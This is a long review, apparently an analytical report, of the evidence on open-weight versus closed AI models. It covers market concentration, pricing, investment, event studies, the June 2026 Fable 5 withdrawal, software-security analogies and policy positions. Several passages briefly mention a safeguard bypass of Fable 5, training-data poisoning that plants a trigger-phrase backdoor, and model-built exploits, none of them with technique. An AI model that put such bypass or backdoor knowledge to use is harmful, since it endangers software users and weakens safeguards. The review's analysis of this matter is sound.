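Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports that the market has become much less concentrated. Du uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and four equal companies score 4 × 25² = 2,500. Du estimates that the index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, while DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13%.

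Most of the decline comes from OpenAI's loss of dominance. Its share alone contributed 65² = 4,225 points in 2023 and 34² = 1,156 in 2026. Closed rivals as well as open ones gained from this. To see how much DeepSeek mattered, suppose it had never existed and the other companies had divided its 13% in proportion to their size. The index in 2026 would then have been

(2,086 − 13²) / 0.87² ≈ 2,533

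and about 82% of the decline would still have happened. Other open developers also took some of the market, so this is not the full contribution of open models.

The market shares are uncertain because Du had no sales data and estimated them from proxies. Zhang and colleagues used revenue on OpenRouter and calculated a concentration index of about 3,500 for the months to May 2026. Anthropic had the highest revenue in 106 of the 116 weeks they studied. Concentration can also be higher for particular uses. Demirer and colleagues found values of 3,000 to 5,000 for programming and nearly 8,000 for translation in 2025.

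Even Du's lower figure for the index exceeds 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 US merger guidelines. Du describes the market as only "moderately concentrated" because the index is now below 2,500.

### Price cuts after open releases

Du also writes that each major open release triggers measurable price cuts by closed competitors, but does not test this release by release. In the closest test, Du searched 60 price records from 2020 to 2026 for a sudden change in price trends and found the strongest break in May 2024. DeepSeek released its open V2 model that month at $0.14 per million input tokens, but OpenAI also released GPT-4o, a closed model priced at $5, down from $30 for GPT-4. A single break can't separate the effects of the two releases. Du also picked the date with the strongest result and then applied an ordinary significance test, which makes a chance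 pattern look more convincing than it is.

Zhang and colleagues looked more closely at the eight weeks from 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Sellers cut prices for 17 of the 246 paid models on OpenRouter, including five of DeepSeek's own and three of Meta's. Price changes of any kind were less frequent than usual. Prices fell by an average of 9% for the models that had been most expensive relative to DeepSeek's V3, and rose by 5% for the least expensive. Some sellers may have responded to DeepSeek, but there was no general price war.

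However, the prices of existing models are a poor place to look for a response, because closed developers rarely change a model's price once it is on sale. Instead, they launch new models that offer more for the money. Zhang and colleagues found that prices, adjusted for capability and features such as speed, fell by 71% a year between early 2024 and October 2026, almost entirely because of new models.

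Competition from R1 may have lowered the price of OpenAI's o3-mini. R1 cost $0.55 per million input tokens, compared with $15 for OpenAI's o1. Eleven days after R1 came out, OpenAI launched o3-mini at $1.10. OpenAI must have developed the model before R1's release, but it could have set the price afterward. We can't tell whether R1 affected the price without knowing what OpenAI had planned to charge.

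The price evidence therefore doesn't support Du's causal claim, but it doesn't rule out a large effect on the launch prices of new models.

### Buyers gain and older models lose value

Closed developers can also lose revenue without changing their prices, because customers leave for better models. Zhang and colleagues found that a typical leading model lost half of its share of OpenRouter revenue within twelve weeks of its first month on sale, and 96% within a year. Newer models from other developers took about four-fifths of the lost share. The study did not separate open rivals from closed ones, so these figures show the effect of competition in general.

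They used a simulation to estimate the effect of better open models. Between early 2024 and spring 2026, the gap between the best model and the best open one narrowed by 0.36 standard deviations, to 0.39. Zhang and colleagues applied another narrowing of that size to a market in which the open alternative starts with 19% of use. In their model, an improvement of *x* standard deviations multiplies a product's appeal by e^(2.74*x*), which is about 2.68 here. The new share is

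(0.19 × 2.68) / (0.81 + 0.19 × 2.68) ≈ 0.39

Doubling the open share doubles the pressure on closed models. If closed developers stopped improving their models while open ones kept advancing, each would lose share at a rate of 66% a year instead of 41%. Companies that build applications on these models would gain a benefit worth 18 to 49% of annual spending on paid models. The lower figure applies if buyers are more sensitive to price.

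In a simulation like this, a better alternative sold at cost must help buyers and hurt rival sellers, so the direction of these effects is unsurprising. Their size is doubtful. In the data, the "open alternative" consists of free services, small models and models that lack test scores, while DeepSeek's paid models count as ordinary competitors. The open alternative's share fell from 27% before May 2025 to 15% afterwards, whereas the simulation predicts that it will rise as open models catch up.

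### More investment or less

If open models take customers away sooner, closed developers have less time to recover what they spent on training. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a leading model with a 60% profit margin must reach an annual sales rate of about three times its development cost within roughly a month of launch to pay for itself. Stronger competition may lead a developer to spend less, because the reward for success is smaller, or to spend more, because it will lose customers even faster if it falls behind. Zhang and colleagues' demand model gives some support to the prediction that spending will fall. In that model, a stronger rival reduces the extra profit from improving one's own model when prices and rivals' plans are held fixed. But rivals' plans would change too, and nobody has estimated the overall effect on investment.

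Zhang and colleagues estimated whether developers invest too little from society's point of view. Developers have an incentive to invest too much because part of the profit from a better model comes at the expense of other developers, and an incentive to invest too little because customers receive benefits that the developer can't charge for. The profit taken from rivals was worth 74% as much as the uncharged benefits, so the incentive to invest was too weak overall. When the simulated open models improved, the figure fell to 51%.

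In this model, stronger open competition therefore widens the gap between actual and ideal investment. The gap can widen even if actual investment rises, because the ideal level may rise faster.

Spending by the leading closed developers has grown quickly. According to Epoch AI estimates cited by Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI spent $8.3 billion on computing for research in 2025, about twice as much as in 2024. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion, 2.7 times as much as in 2024. OpenAI's revenue was also growing by a factor of about 3 a year, and Anthropic's by about 4.5. Competition from open models did not stop this growth, but we don't know how much the two companies would have invested without that competition.

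Total investment also includes spending by open developers, who can change their plans, as Meta did when it kept Muse Spark's weights private. If Meta did this to earn more from the model, it might invest more in the next one, but other companies would lose a model they could build on. They might then have to train their own, which would raise total spending without necessarily producing better models. Some of the rise in investment after a company stops publishing weights could therefore be paying for duplicated work.

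## Before-and-after studies of releases and withdrawals

Before-and-after studies track the same people or prices from before a release to after it. Other things also change over those weeks, and researchers have two main ways to account for them.

### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Difference-in-differences uses a comparison group. Suppose that language-model researchers make 10 changes to their code per week before a release and 15 after it, while other programmers go from 8 to 10. The estimated effect, in changes per week, is

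(15 − 10) − (10 − 8) = 3

The method assumes that without the release, the researchers' activity would also have risen by 2. If excitement about chatbots would have raised it by 4 anyway, the release added only 1. Analysts can partly check this assumption by seeing whether the two groups' activity moved in parallel before the release.

An event study compares an outcome with its own usual course. Suppose that a chip company's shares normally move in line with the stock market. Around a release, the market falls by 2% and the shares fall by 5%. The unexplained change, in percentage points, is

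−5 − (−2) = −3

The change in share prices in a window around a release measures the release's effect only if nothing else moved the shares in that window and investors hadn't expected the release. A short window includes less unrelated news but misses slow reactions.

### GitHub activity after LLaMA

Besides setting out a theory of why companies publish models, Habibi studied LLaMA's effect on research with a difference-in-differences design. Habibi counted contributions on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, over 21 weeks around Meta's announcement of LLaMA on 24 February 2023. These included changes to code and reviews of other people's changes. The affected group was about 6,400 people, excluding Meta's employees, who had worked on code for papers about language models. The comparison group was about 4,800 contributors to 20 popular projects outside AI.

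In the main estimate, the researchers' activity rose by 120% relative to the comparison group (135% for academics and 89% for people in industry). Across different methods and time spans, the estimates ranged from 40% to 140%. Habibi wanted to show that an open release can stimulate research, not to measure the size of the effect, and says the data don't support strong causal claims.

The percentages look larger than the change in total activity because each person counts equally. If one researcher goes from 0.2 contributions a week to 1, a rise of 400%, and another goes from 20 to 22, a rise of 10%, the average rise is 205%, but their combined output grows by only 14%. Using plain counts, Habibi estimated an effect of 0.78 extra contributions per person per week. Another version of that analysis gives 1.133. If this is a ratio, as its size suggests, total contributions rose by about 13%.

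The two groups' trends already differed somewhat before LLaMA. Habibi allowed for a steady difference in trend, which raised the estimate slightly. Reweighting the comparison group to match the researchers' earlier activity gave similar results. Neither adjustment fully solves the problem if interest in language models was speeding up for other reasons, such as the release of ChatGPT less than three months before LLaMA.

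The way Habibi selected researchers may also have created part of the rise. The study drew them from a list of papers downloaded in January 2024. Someone whose first language-model paper appeared in June 2023 was probably writing code for it that spring, with or without LLaMA. Unless Habibi excluded such people, the affected group includes some researchers who were selected because of work they did after the release.

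GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, so Habibi repeated the analysis with daily data that stopped the day before. The rise was smaller but still statistically significant, and the longer daily series shows no jump when GPT-4 came out. This check is useful, but it can't rule out every other event that might explain the rise, such as OpenAI starting to sell programmers cheap access to the model behind ChatGPT on 1 March.

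It is also unclear which change in access the study measures. In the week between Meta's announcement and the leak, when only approved applicants could get the weights, the researchers' activity fell sharply. Habibi suggests that they were exploring the new model instead of working on existing projects, but most of them could not have had the weights yet. The later rise followed both the leak and the official release, and Habibi had no direct data on who used LLaMA. The study therefore can't show whether open release stimulated more research than giving access only to approved applicants would have.

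More activity may not mean more discovery. Ten contributions may be ten corrections to one file, and dozens of teams may have made the same modification. Habibi also looked only at changes to public code, and found a clear rise among academics but not in industry. The study is reasonable evidence that language-model researchers became busier in the spring of 2023, but weaker evidence that LLaMA was the reason.

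### Bond yields around 47 releases

Market prices change within days, which makes them convenient for event studies. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it and holds it until the borrower repays, and it rises when the bond's price falls. Traders measure changes in yields in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. A rise from 4.25% to 4.35% is 10 basis points, and a government that borrows $1 billion at the new rate pays $1 million more interest per year.

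Björkegren tracked US government bond yields from 15 trading days before each of 47 model releases to 15 trading days after. Long-term yields rose by a median of about 10 basis points around the 23 open releases and fell by a median of about 10 around the 24 closed ones. In a regression that allowed for the general trend and for overlapping windows, 30-year yields rose by 11 to 15 basis points around open releases and fell by 13 to 18 around closed ones.

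Björkegren extended a 2025 study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, which covered mostly closed models and found only falls. The falls totaled 1.5 percentage points over 2023 and 2024. When Björkegren included open models, the total effect was hard to distinguish from zero.

One interpretation is that open releases made investors expect faster growth or greater danger, and closed releases did the opposite. People who expect to be much richer, or expect a catastrophe, have less reason to save, and when people save less, borrowers have to offer higher yields. This interpretation has a large gap, because yields would rise whether investors expected a boom or a disaster.

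Björkegren also suggests that open models let more kinds of companies invest in AI, and that those companies then borrow more. Expected inflation seems to account for some of the pattern, since yields on inflation-protected bonds moved less. Another possibility is that the release dates coincided with other market news. Björkegren checked whether the models' capability, their distance from the best model of the time or changes in forecasts of general AI could explain the difference. For the open models, he also compared Chinese developers with others. None of these explained the pattern consistently.

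The 47 windows overlap, so the sample is effectively smaller than 47. Each window covers 31 trading days, which gives a total of 1,457, roughly twice the number of trading days in the whole period. For example, OpenAI released the open model gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 and the closed model GPT-5 two days later, so almost the same bond movements count towards both groups. The regression can separate overlapping effects only by assuming that they are additive.

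The contrast between open and closed releases held up in most of Björkegren's checks, including one that reshuffled the release dates between the two groups. The rise around open releases is less certain, because most of its median path fell within the range that covered 90% of the median paths around randomly chosen dates.

The timing is also odd, because yields began to move in the seven trading days before a release and levelled off afterwards. Investors may have heard about some models early, but stock markets took several days to react to DeepSeek's R1 even after it was public. Bond traders would have had to anticipate both the release and whether the weights would be open. I would treat the result as an interesting pattern that needs testing on more releases. Even if confirmed, it would show what investors believed about open models rather than what the models did to the economy.

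### Shares after DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), by an economist at Italy's central bank, compares two releases in more detail. It records price changes over the few days when, according to market commentary, investors were reacting to each model.

| Shares or index | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
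|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| SOX (chip companies) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | No figure | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.ai | No figure | −35.1% |

The broad US indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies lost most. DeepSeek had reported very low training costs, including about $5.6 million for the base model, which led investors to doubt that AI companies would need so many chips. Kimi K3 cost about as much to use as other leading models. Taboga thinks investors saw it mainly as a new competitor for companies that sell similar models and have few other businesses. Zhipu and MiniMax, the open-model developers that lost most in the K3 table, fit that description, while Alibaba and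 Tencent have large businesses outside AI.

Taboga calls these figures descriptive because they don't isolate the effect of either release. Companies were reporting their earnings in both periods. In July 2026, investors were also revaluing chip companies in general, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. These events could have made the falls larger or smaller, so the figures aren't upper limits on the effect of the releases. The figures also depend on the dates chosen. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, but Taboga's window starts four days later, when prices began to move.

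Neither case isolates the effect of openness. R1's weights came out together with its low prices and the claims about its training costs. K3's weights were not available until 27 July, ten days after Taboga's window closed, so investors were reacting to a hosted service and a promise to publish the weights. Their first reaction may also have been wrong. Taboga reports that in the eighteen months after R1, the use of open models rose sharply, but the use of closed models kept growing and demand for AI chips did not decline.

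### Startups that develop in the open

*Can startups generate a competitive advantage with open AI tools?* (Impink and Langburd Wright, 2025) compared software startups that had adopted generative AI with similar ones that had not. Startups that used it "in open product development" raised about 15% less funding, especially in markets where many similar companies had done the same. Startups that aimed at broad markets and adopted a tool within six months of its release raised roughly 30% more.

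"Open" here seems to describe how the startups work, so this result may not be evidence that open models are bad for most startups and good for a few. A company that develops its product in public lets competitors see and copy what it does with AI, whether the model it uses is open or closed. Impink and Langburd Wright also describe their subject as the adoption of open-source generative AI, which does not necessarily mean models with downloadable weights. To measure the effect of open weights, they would have had to compare startups that used open-weight models with startups that used closed ones.

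Matching also can't remove differences that the researchers didn't observe. For example, a startup may turn to free tools because it is already struggling to raise money.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government took a closed model away from its users, which gave researchers a chance to see what those users would switch to. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and was available to the public, while only a few trusted organisations could use Mythos 5. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune.

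The order also applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, which it could do only because the weights were private. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that some American organisations regained Mythos 5 after the government approved their access on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Published accounts put the shutdown at 18 or 19 days, depending on how they count.

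The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. Anthropic says less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, blocking this use of Fable 5 deprived attackers of little. But the claim rests on Anthropic's own test, and nobody appears to have published a comparison of attacks before and during the shutdown.

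The withdrawal overlapped with the release of GLM-5.2. Z.ai opened the model to subscribers of its programming service on 13 June and published the weights on 16 June, according to Willison's *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026). Many accounts say the model came out one day after the ban, which is true only of the subscription service. Z.ai did not build the model in response to the order. A Chinese news report of 14 June, 新智元's *Fable 5突遭下架，GLM-5.2全量开放* (2026), says some subscribers had started testing it about two days earlier. Z.ai may still have chosen the date of the wider launch with the ban in mind.

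### Where Fable 5's users went

R Street's *Model Panic*, a commentary from an American think tank, argues that such restrictions redirect users to other models, citing GLM-5.2 as an example, but it offers no usage data. Three other sources include usage data, but none follows individual users from Fable 5 to an open model.

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, studied 297 programmers on GitHub who had used Fable 5 in the three days before the ban. Anthropic's Claude Code can label a proposed code change with the model that helped with it. Fable 5's share of these programmers' labelled proposals fell from 82.3% before the ban to 0.9% during it, when Opus 4.8 accounted for 74.6%. Many of the programmers therefore moved to another closed model from the same company. But the comparison includes only proposals with a Claude label, so it can't show how much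 the same people used GLM-5.2 through other tools.

Hua also used difference-in-differences to estimate what the programmers lost, with 8,908 users of Opus 4.8 as the comparison group. The share of proposals accepted within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available (interval −1.4 to +4.3). This is compatible with no effect, but the measure had little room to improve because more than 90% of proposals were accepted anyway. In a sample that Hua checked, the programmers who wrote the accepted proposals had approved 95% of them themselves. The result suggests that losing the model did little visible damage to this group's work over less than three weeks. The study did not measure the effect on companies that might have come to depend on Fable 5 over a year.

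The blog post *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) collected OpenRouter's traffic by developer. It gets some dates wrong, including the date of Fable 5's return, and its traffic shares are approximate. The last column below shows each share's change relative to its starting level.

| Developer | 9–15 June | 23–29 June | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 20.7% | 17.6% | −15% |
| Google | 8.7% | 7.3% | −16% |
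| DeepSeek | 24.5% | 22.1% | −10% |
| MiniMax | 15.6% | 11.3% | −28% |
| Tencent | 13.2% | 10.6% | −20% |
| Xiaomi | 14.3% | 15.1% | +6% |
| OpenAI | 2.9% | 4.5% | +55% |
| Z.ai (GLM-5.2 only) | 0% | 6.7% | New |

The post concludes that GLM took most of the share that Anthropic lost. But the order did not affect Google, Tencent or MiniMax, and Google lost about the same proportion of its share as Anthropic, while the other two lost more. A popular new model could have produced this pattern without a ban.

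How much traffic GLM could have taken from Anthropic also depends on what Anthropic's traffic would otherwise have been. Anthropic's traffic fell by 0.32 trillion tokens between the two weeks, while the combined traffic of GLM-5.2 and its predecessor, GLM-5.1, rose by about 1.9 trillion. If every token Anthropic lost went to GLM, that explains about a sixth of GLM's gain. But total traffic was growing. If Anthropic would otherwise have kept its 20.7% share, its traffic was about 1 trillion tokens lower than it would have been, which is roughly half of GLM's gain.

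From 13 to 15 June, Fable 5 was gone but GLM-5.2 had not yet appeared on OpenRouter. GLM-5.1 processed 42, 36 and 50 billion tokens on those days, less than its earlier average of about 63 billion. GLM traffic jumped to 262 billion tokens on 16 June and 600 billion on 17 June, as Z.ai launched GLM-5.2. This suggests that the launch contributed more to the increase than the ban did. The evidence is weak because two of the three days were a weekend and GLM-5.1 was a poorer substitute for Fable 5 than GLM-5.2 was.

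Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) covers a similar service used by software companies. Open-weight developers' share of the service's tokens rose from 11% in April to 29% in June. Most of the increase came from DeepSeek's continued growth, and the June figure includes the days before the ban. GLM-5.2's daily traffic grew about fiftyfold from 16 June to the end of the month, but new models start with very little traffic. Fable 5 had also had little time to attract users. In its first four days, it received 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8.

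The overlap makes it impossible to tell from these totals how many people switched to open models because of the ban. GLM-5.2 would have gained users anyway, since it was new and much cheaper than Anthropic's models. The ban may have brought it more, but estimating how many would require a similar launch without a ban for comparison. The totals also can't show how much the open weights mattered. Willison found nine companies selling access to GLM-5.2 on OpenRouter the day after its weights came out, but their customers might have been just as willing to rent a closed model at the same price.

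Fable 5's return does not provide a clean comparison either, because Anthropic changed the terms. Until 7 July, subscribers could use at most half of their weekly allowance on the model, and after that they had to pay for it separately. A stricter filter also blocked more harmless programming requests. In the first two weeks of July, 26.9% of the labelled proposals in Hua's study named Fable 5, compared with 82.3% before the ban. Some users may have stayed away because they feared another shutdown, but the new limits alone could explain the drop.

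## Analogies and expert reviews behind current policy

Policymakers had to take positions on open release before most of the evidence existed. They drew on decades of data about open-source software and the disclosure of software flaws, and asked expert panels to assess what was known about AI itself.

### What free software is worth

Supporters of open release often begin their case with Linux. R Street points out that this free operating system runs over 96% of the top million servers and all 500 of the fastest supercomputers.

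The best-known estimate of what such software is worth comes from Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou of Harvard Business School. (Nagle also co-wrote the estimate that buyers were missing $24.8 billion in savings from open models.) They calculated that programmers could rewrite the most widely used packages once for $4.15 billion. If every company had to write its own version of each package it uses, the bill would be $8.8 trillion. Companies spent about $3.4 trillion on software in 2020, so their spending without open source would be

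(3.4 + 8.8) / 3.4 ≈ 3.6

times as high, which the study gives as 3.5.

The $8.8 trillion estimate depends almost entirely on what companies would do without open source software. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, objects that they wouldn't each write their own version, because somebody would write the software once and sell it. The original study covers that case in an appendix, where Whitacre finds a figure of only $177 million. That figure seems too low, since it is about 4% of the cost of writing the software once, and no seller would do the work unless the income recurred for many years. The range still shows that the $8.8 trillion estimate is of little use to policymakers. The same problem arises with AI models, because without open weights, few companies would train their own model and most would rent a closed one.

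Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) cite two broader estimates in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels. A 2021 European Commission study estimated that openness adds €65 to 95 billion a year to the EU's economy, and a 2024 study estimated that open-source software would add about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that evidence specific to open-weight models is limited and that they are inferring a similar benefit.

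The inference from open-source software to open models is weakest for the benefits of pooled work. Thousands of programmers can improve one shared version of Linux, but people who fine-tune an open model mostly produce thousands of separate variants, and the original developer usually trains the next version. Running a copy of Linux also costs almost nothing, unlike running a copy of the open model Kimi K3.

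### Whether open code is safer

The programmer Eric Raymond argued that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Sceptics reply that people who could read the code often don't. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found that flaws in the original code of OpenBSD, an open-source operating system known for its security, had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years.

*Security of Open Source and Closed Source Software* (Schryen, 2009) compared published flaws in 17 widely used packages. The flaws in open and closed software did not differ significantly in severity. In half of the cases, the open software had shorter gaps between published flaws, and in the other half there was no difference. A shorter gap could mean that open software has more flaws or that people find them more easily, so counts of published flaws have the same detection bias as counts of AI misuse.

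Schryen and Rich (2010) added data on patches, the updates that fix flaws. They concluded that the severity of flaws depends on the type of application, that patching depends on the policy of the community that develops it, and that neither depends on whether the code is open. They studied only 17 packages, from operating systems to email programs, so they could easily have missed a modest effect of openness. But their result does not support a general rule that open software is safer or more dangerous.

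Even if the rule were true of code, it would not automatically apply to weights. A programmer can read a faulty line of code and see why it is wrong, but nobody can do that with the 117 billion numbers in gpt-oss-120b. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can make a model misbehave in response to a particular phrase. Someone who has the weights can test many phrases and study the model's internal activity, but can't find the trigger phrase by reading them.

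Outsiders find problems in open models, and some of the research that uncovers them requires the weights, so it is reasonable to expect some benefit from scrutiny. The software studies cannot show how large that benefit is.

### Publishing a flaw

A closer analogy is the old dispute over whether researchers should publish the flaws they find in software. Publication alerts users and pressures the software's maker, but it also helps attackers find the flaws.

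Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, examined how quickly vendors issued patches before and after a flaw became public. Disclosure multiplied the chance of a patch at any given moment by nearly 2.5. They also found that open-source vendors patched faster than closed-source vendors, which conflicts with Schryen and Rich's conclusion.

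In an earlier study, *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang found that patching an already public flaw reduced attacks. Patching a secret flaw caused a temporary spike in attacks, presumably because the patch showed attackers what was wrong. GLM-5.3 used the same kind of information when it built Firefox exploits from Mozilla's published fixes.

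Open code may make this worse. In *Does Open Source Code Increase Risk of Attacks based on Software Vulnerabilities?*, Ransbotham compared attempts to exploit open and closed software, using two years of alerts from intrusion detection systems. The data included 400 million alerts, according to the Russian computer-security magazine Xakep (2010). Attackers tended to exploit flaws in open-source software sooner and more often. However, alerts count attempts rather than successful break-ins, and open-source programs may run on more exposed machines than closed ones.

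A simple calculation shows why publication can still be worthwhile:

attacks before the patch = attacks per day × days until the patch

Suppose a maker would take 50 days on average to patch a secret flaw, which attracts 10 attacks a day, or 500 in total. If disclosure makes a patch 2.5 times as likely on any given day, the average wait falls to 20 days. Disclosure then reduces the total as long as attacks stay below 25 a day. (The 50 days and 10 attacks are invented, and the calculation assumes that everyone installs the patch at once.)

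Software users install patches because the patches protect them, but someone who uses an open-weight model to attack others has no reason to install an update that makes the model refuse. That copy may never be patched, however quickly the developer releases a fix.

The analogy fits accidents better. If an open model is easy to trick, a company that has built a customer-service program on it has a motive to install a corrected version, just as it would a software patch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that such companies inherit the model's flaws, though its developer can't guarantee they will adopt a fix.

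The analogy with software disclosure also works better if the "patch" is a defence outside the model. Publishing a capable hacking model might push software makers to fix their products sooner, as disclosing flaws did. Giving defenders access before publication resembles the common practice of telling a software maker about a flaw some weeks before telling the public. Nobody appears to have measured whether open releases speed up defences in this way, so the 2.5 figure for disclosure can't be applied to them.

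### What the official reviews concluded

The first large official review was *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department. President Biden had requested it in an October 2023 executive order. NTIA gathered 332 public comments, held two public events and reviewed existing research, but ran no experiments of its own.

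NTIA concluded in July 2024 that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions on open models were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to monitor the risks, measure how long open models take to match closed ones, and prepare to restrict access if the risks grew. It acknowledged that, under this plan, the evidence for a restriction might arrive only after someone had released the dangerous model.

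The review was also limited to powerful models with at least tens of billions of parameters. It treated models with fewer than 10 billion as part of the existing technology against which it compared the larger ones. That baseline would include the early versions of Stable Diffusion, which had about a billion parameters, although some of the best-documented harm from open release involved them.

US policy has since changed direction more than once. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and that July the administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight models. CAISI's tests of Chinese models now provide the kind of lag estimate that NTIA wanted. However, the models that the government blocked in June 2026 were closed, and the ban it floated the following month was on Chinese models rather than open models in general.

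The *International AI Safety Report* draws on a wider group, with over 100 experts and an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It summarises research and makes no policy recommendations. In the November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues judged that technical protections for open-weight models "remain immature".

In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the added risk if the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk the decision-maker will tolerate. For more capable models, they said developers should evaluate risks first, including what the model can do after someone removes its protections. They wrote that nobody knows how well available protections work against real attackers, and identified this as a major gap in the evidence. They also found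 little concrete evidence on whether society's defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, work against AI-assisted attacks.

Reviews like this go out of date quickly. The 2026 edition used data from 2025 and put open models up to about a year behind closed ones. Epoch AI's later estimates put the gap at three to four months. The 2026 edition also came out before Mythos Preview, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

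*Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), is the newest official study. It examines the growing risk that open-source AI will spread to malicious non-state groups, and why policy has not kept pace. UNIDIR's *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025) set out the programme behind this work, in which the institute planned to map how malicious actors could get hold of AI and then ask whether arms-control rules could help. That is a sensible way to study the danger, but it starts from proliferation and isn't designed to measure what open release adds to research or competition.

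None of these reviews quantified the effect of openness. In August 2026, Casper and colleagues still described the added risk of open models over closed ones as unclear.

### Export controls and China's debate

Export controls work much better on closed models than on open ones. A government can order a company to stop serving foreign customers, as the United States did with Fable 5, but it can't recall a file that people abroad already have. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have restricted exports of the most advanced closed weights and exempted published ones. Four months later it announced that it would rescind the rule.

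Chinese officials face the same trade-off, because published models win foreign users for Chinese companies but also give away technology to rivals. Özcan and colleagues asked in 2025 whether Beijing might limit open releases to protect its strategic interests. According to R Street, Beijing appeared by summer 2026 to be considering limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover both open and closed models and focus on issues such as content control and intellectual property. TC260, the national standards body for cybersecurity, has since recommended that developers and open-source communities work together to disclose risks and define prohibited uses.

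Governments may find some room for agreement on open-weight risks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls managing these risks an "area of mutual interest", because published models cross borders and no single developer can control them.

### Three positions

R Street wants the United States to promote open release. Its main evidence is the attempt to restrict Mythos Preview. Within weeks, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle reported comparable results from older open models working together, so R Street argues that restricting one model doesn't contain a capability. This is a good argument against relying on access restrictions alone, but the firms' results concern finding flaws, and open models were still well behind at exploiting them. R Street also says GLM-5.2 is within one percentage point of the leading American models. That may be true of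 some tests, but CAISI found much larger gaps on others.

A large part of the technology industry takes a similar view. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with 25 signatories, appeared on 24 July, three days before the weights of Kimi K3. The later list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has more than 250 signatories, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon. The signatories ask the government to fund computing for start-ups and researchers, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They accept that developers can't control published weights or easily trace modified versions, but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders don't see. The break-in at Hugging Face supports the point about defenders. For its other claims, the letter relies on the history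 of open-source software and cites no studies of AI.

The second position is to allow open release under conditions. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which developers publish most models freely but give only vetted researchers access to the riskiest. They note that current practice is inconsistent. Anthropic applied extra protections to Claude Opus 4 because of the risk of biological and other weapons, while DeepSeek published a model with higher general test scores under few constraints. They concede that general scores don't measure danger, but the example shows that one company's caution achieves little if others don't share it.

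Under their proposal, the file can leak, as LLaMA's did. Özcan and colleagues also suggest "sandboxes", in which researchers experiment with a model without receiving the file. This would prevent that kind of leak, but the developer would still decide which experiments are possible.

Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.ai give a more detailed version in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They sort models into three zones:

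| Zone | Judgement | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is acceptable even after others modify the model | Full publication of the weights |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with protections by the developer and hosting platforms | Staged release, vetted access or a hosted service |
| Red | The model crosses a line, for example in cyberattacks or biology | Suspended until a new evaluation |

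Concordia AI and Z.ai argue that the lines between zones should be stricter for open models than for closed ones, because developers lose most other protections once the weights are public. The hard part is deciding which zone a model belongs in. They recommend an overall judgement of the model's abilities, its likely attackers, where people will use it and how well society can cope. They give no formula for combining these factors, so two honest evaluators could put the same model in different zones.

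The third position is to keep the most dangerous models closed. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued that the extreme risks of some future models could outweigh the benefits of publishing them, at least at first. They relied on what such models might be able to do, since there were no recorded major attacks to cite. Later tests have made the concern about hacking more concrete, but there is still no publicly known catastrophe. Özcan and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence of safety, while supporters of openness can reply that predictions of harm from GPT-2 did not come true either.

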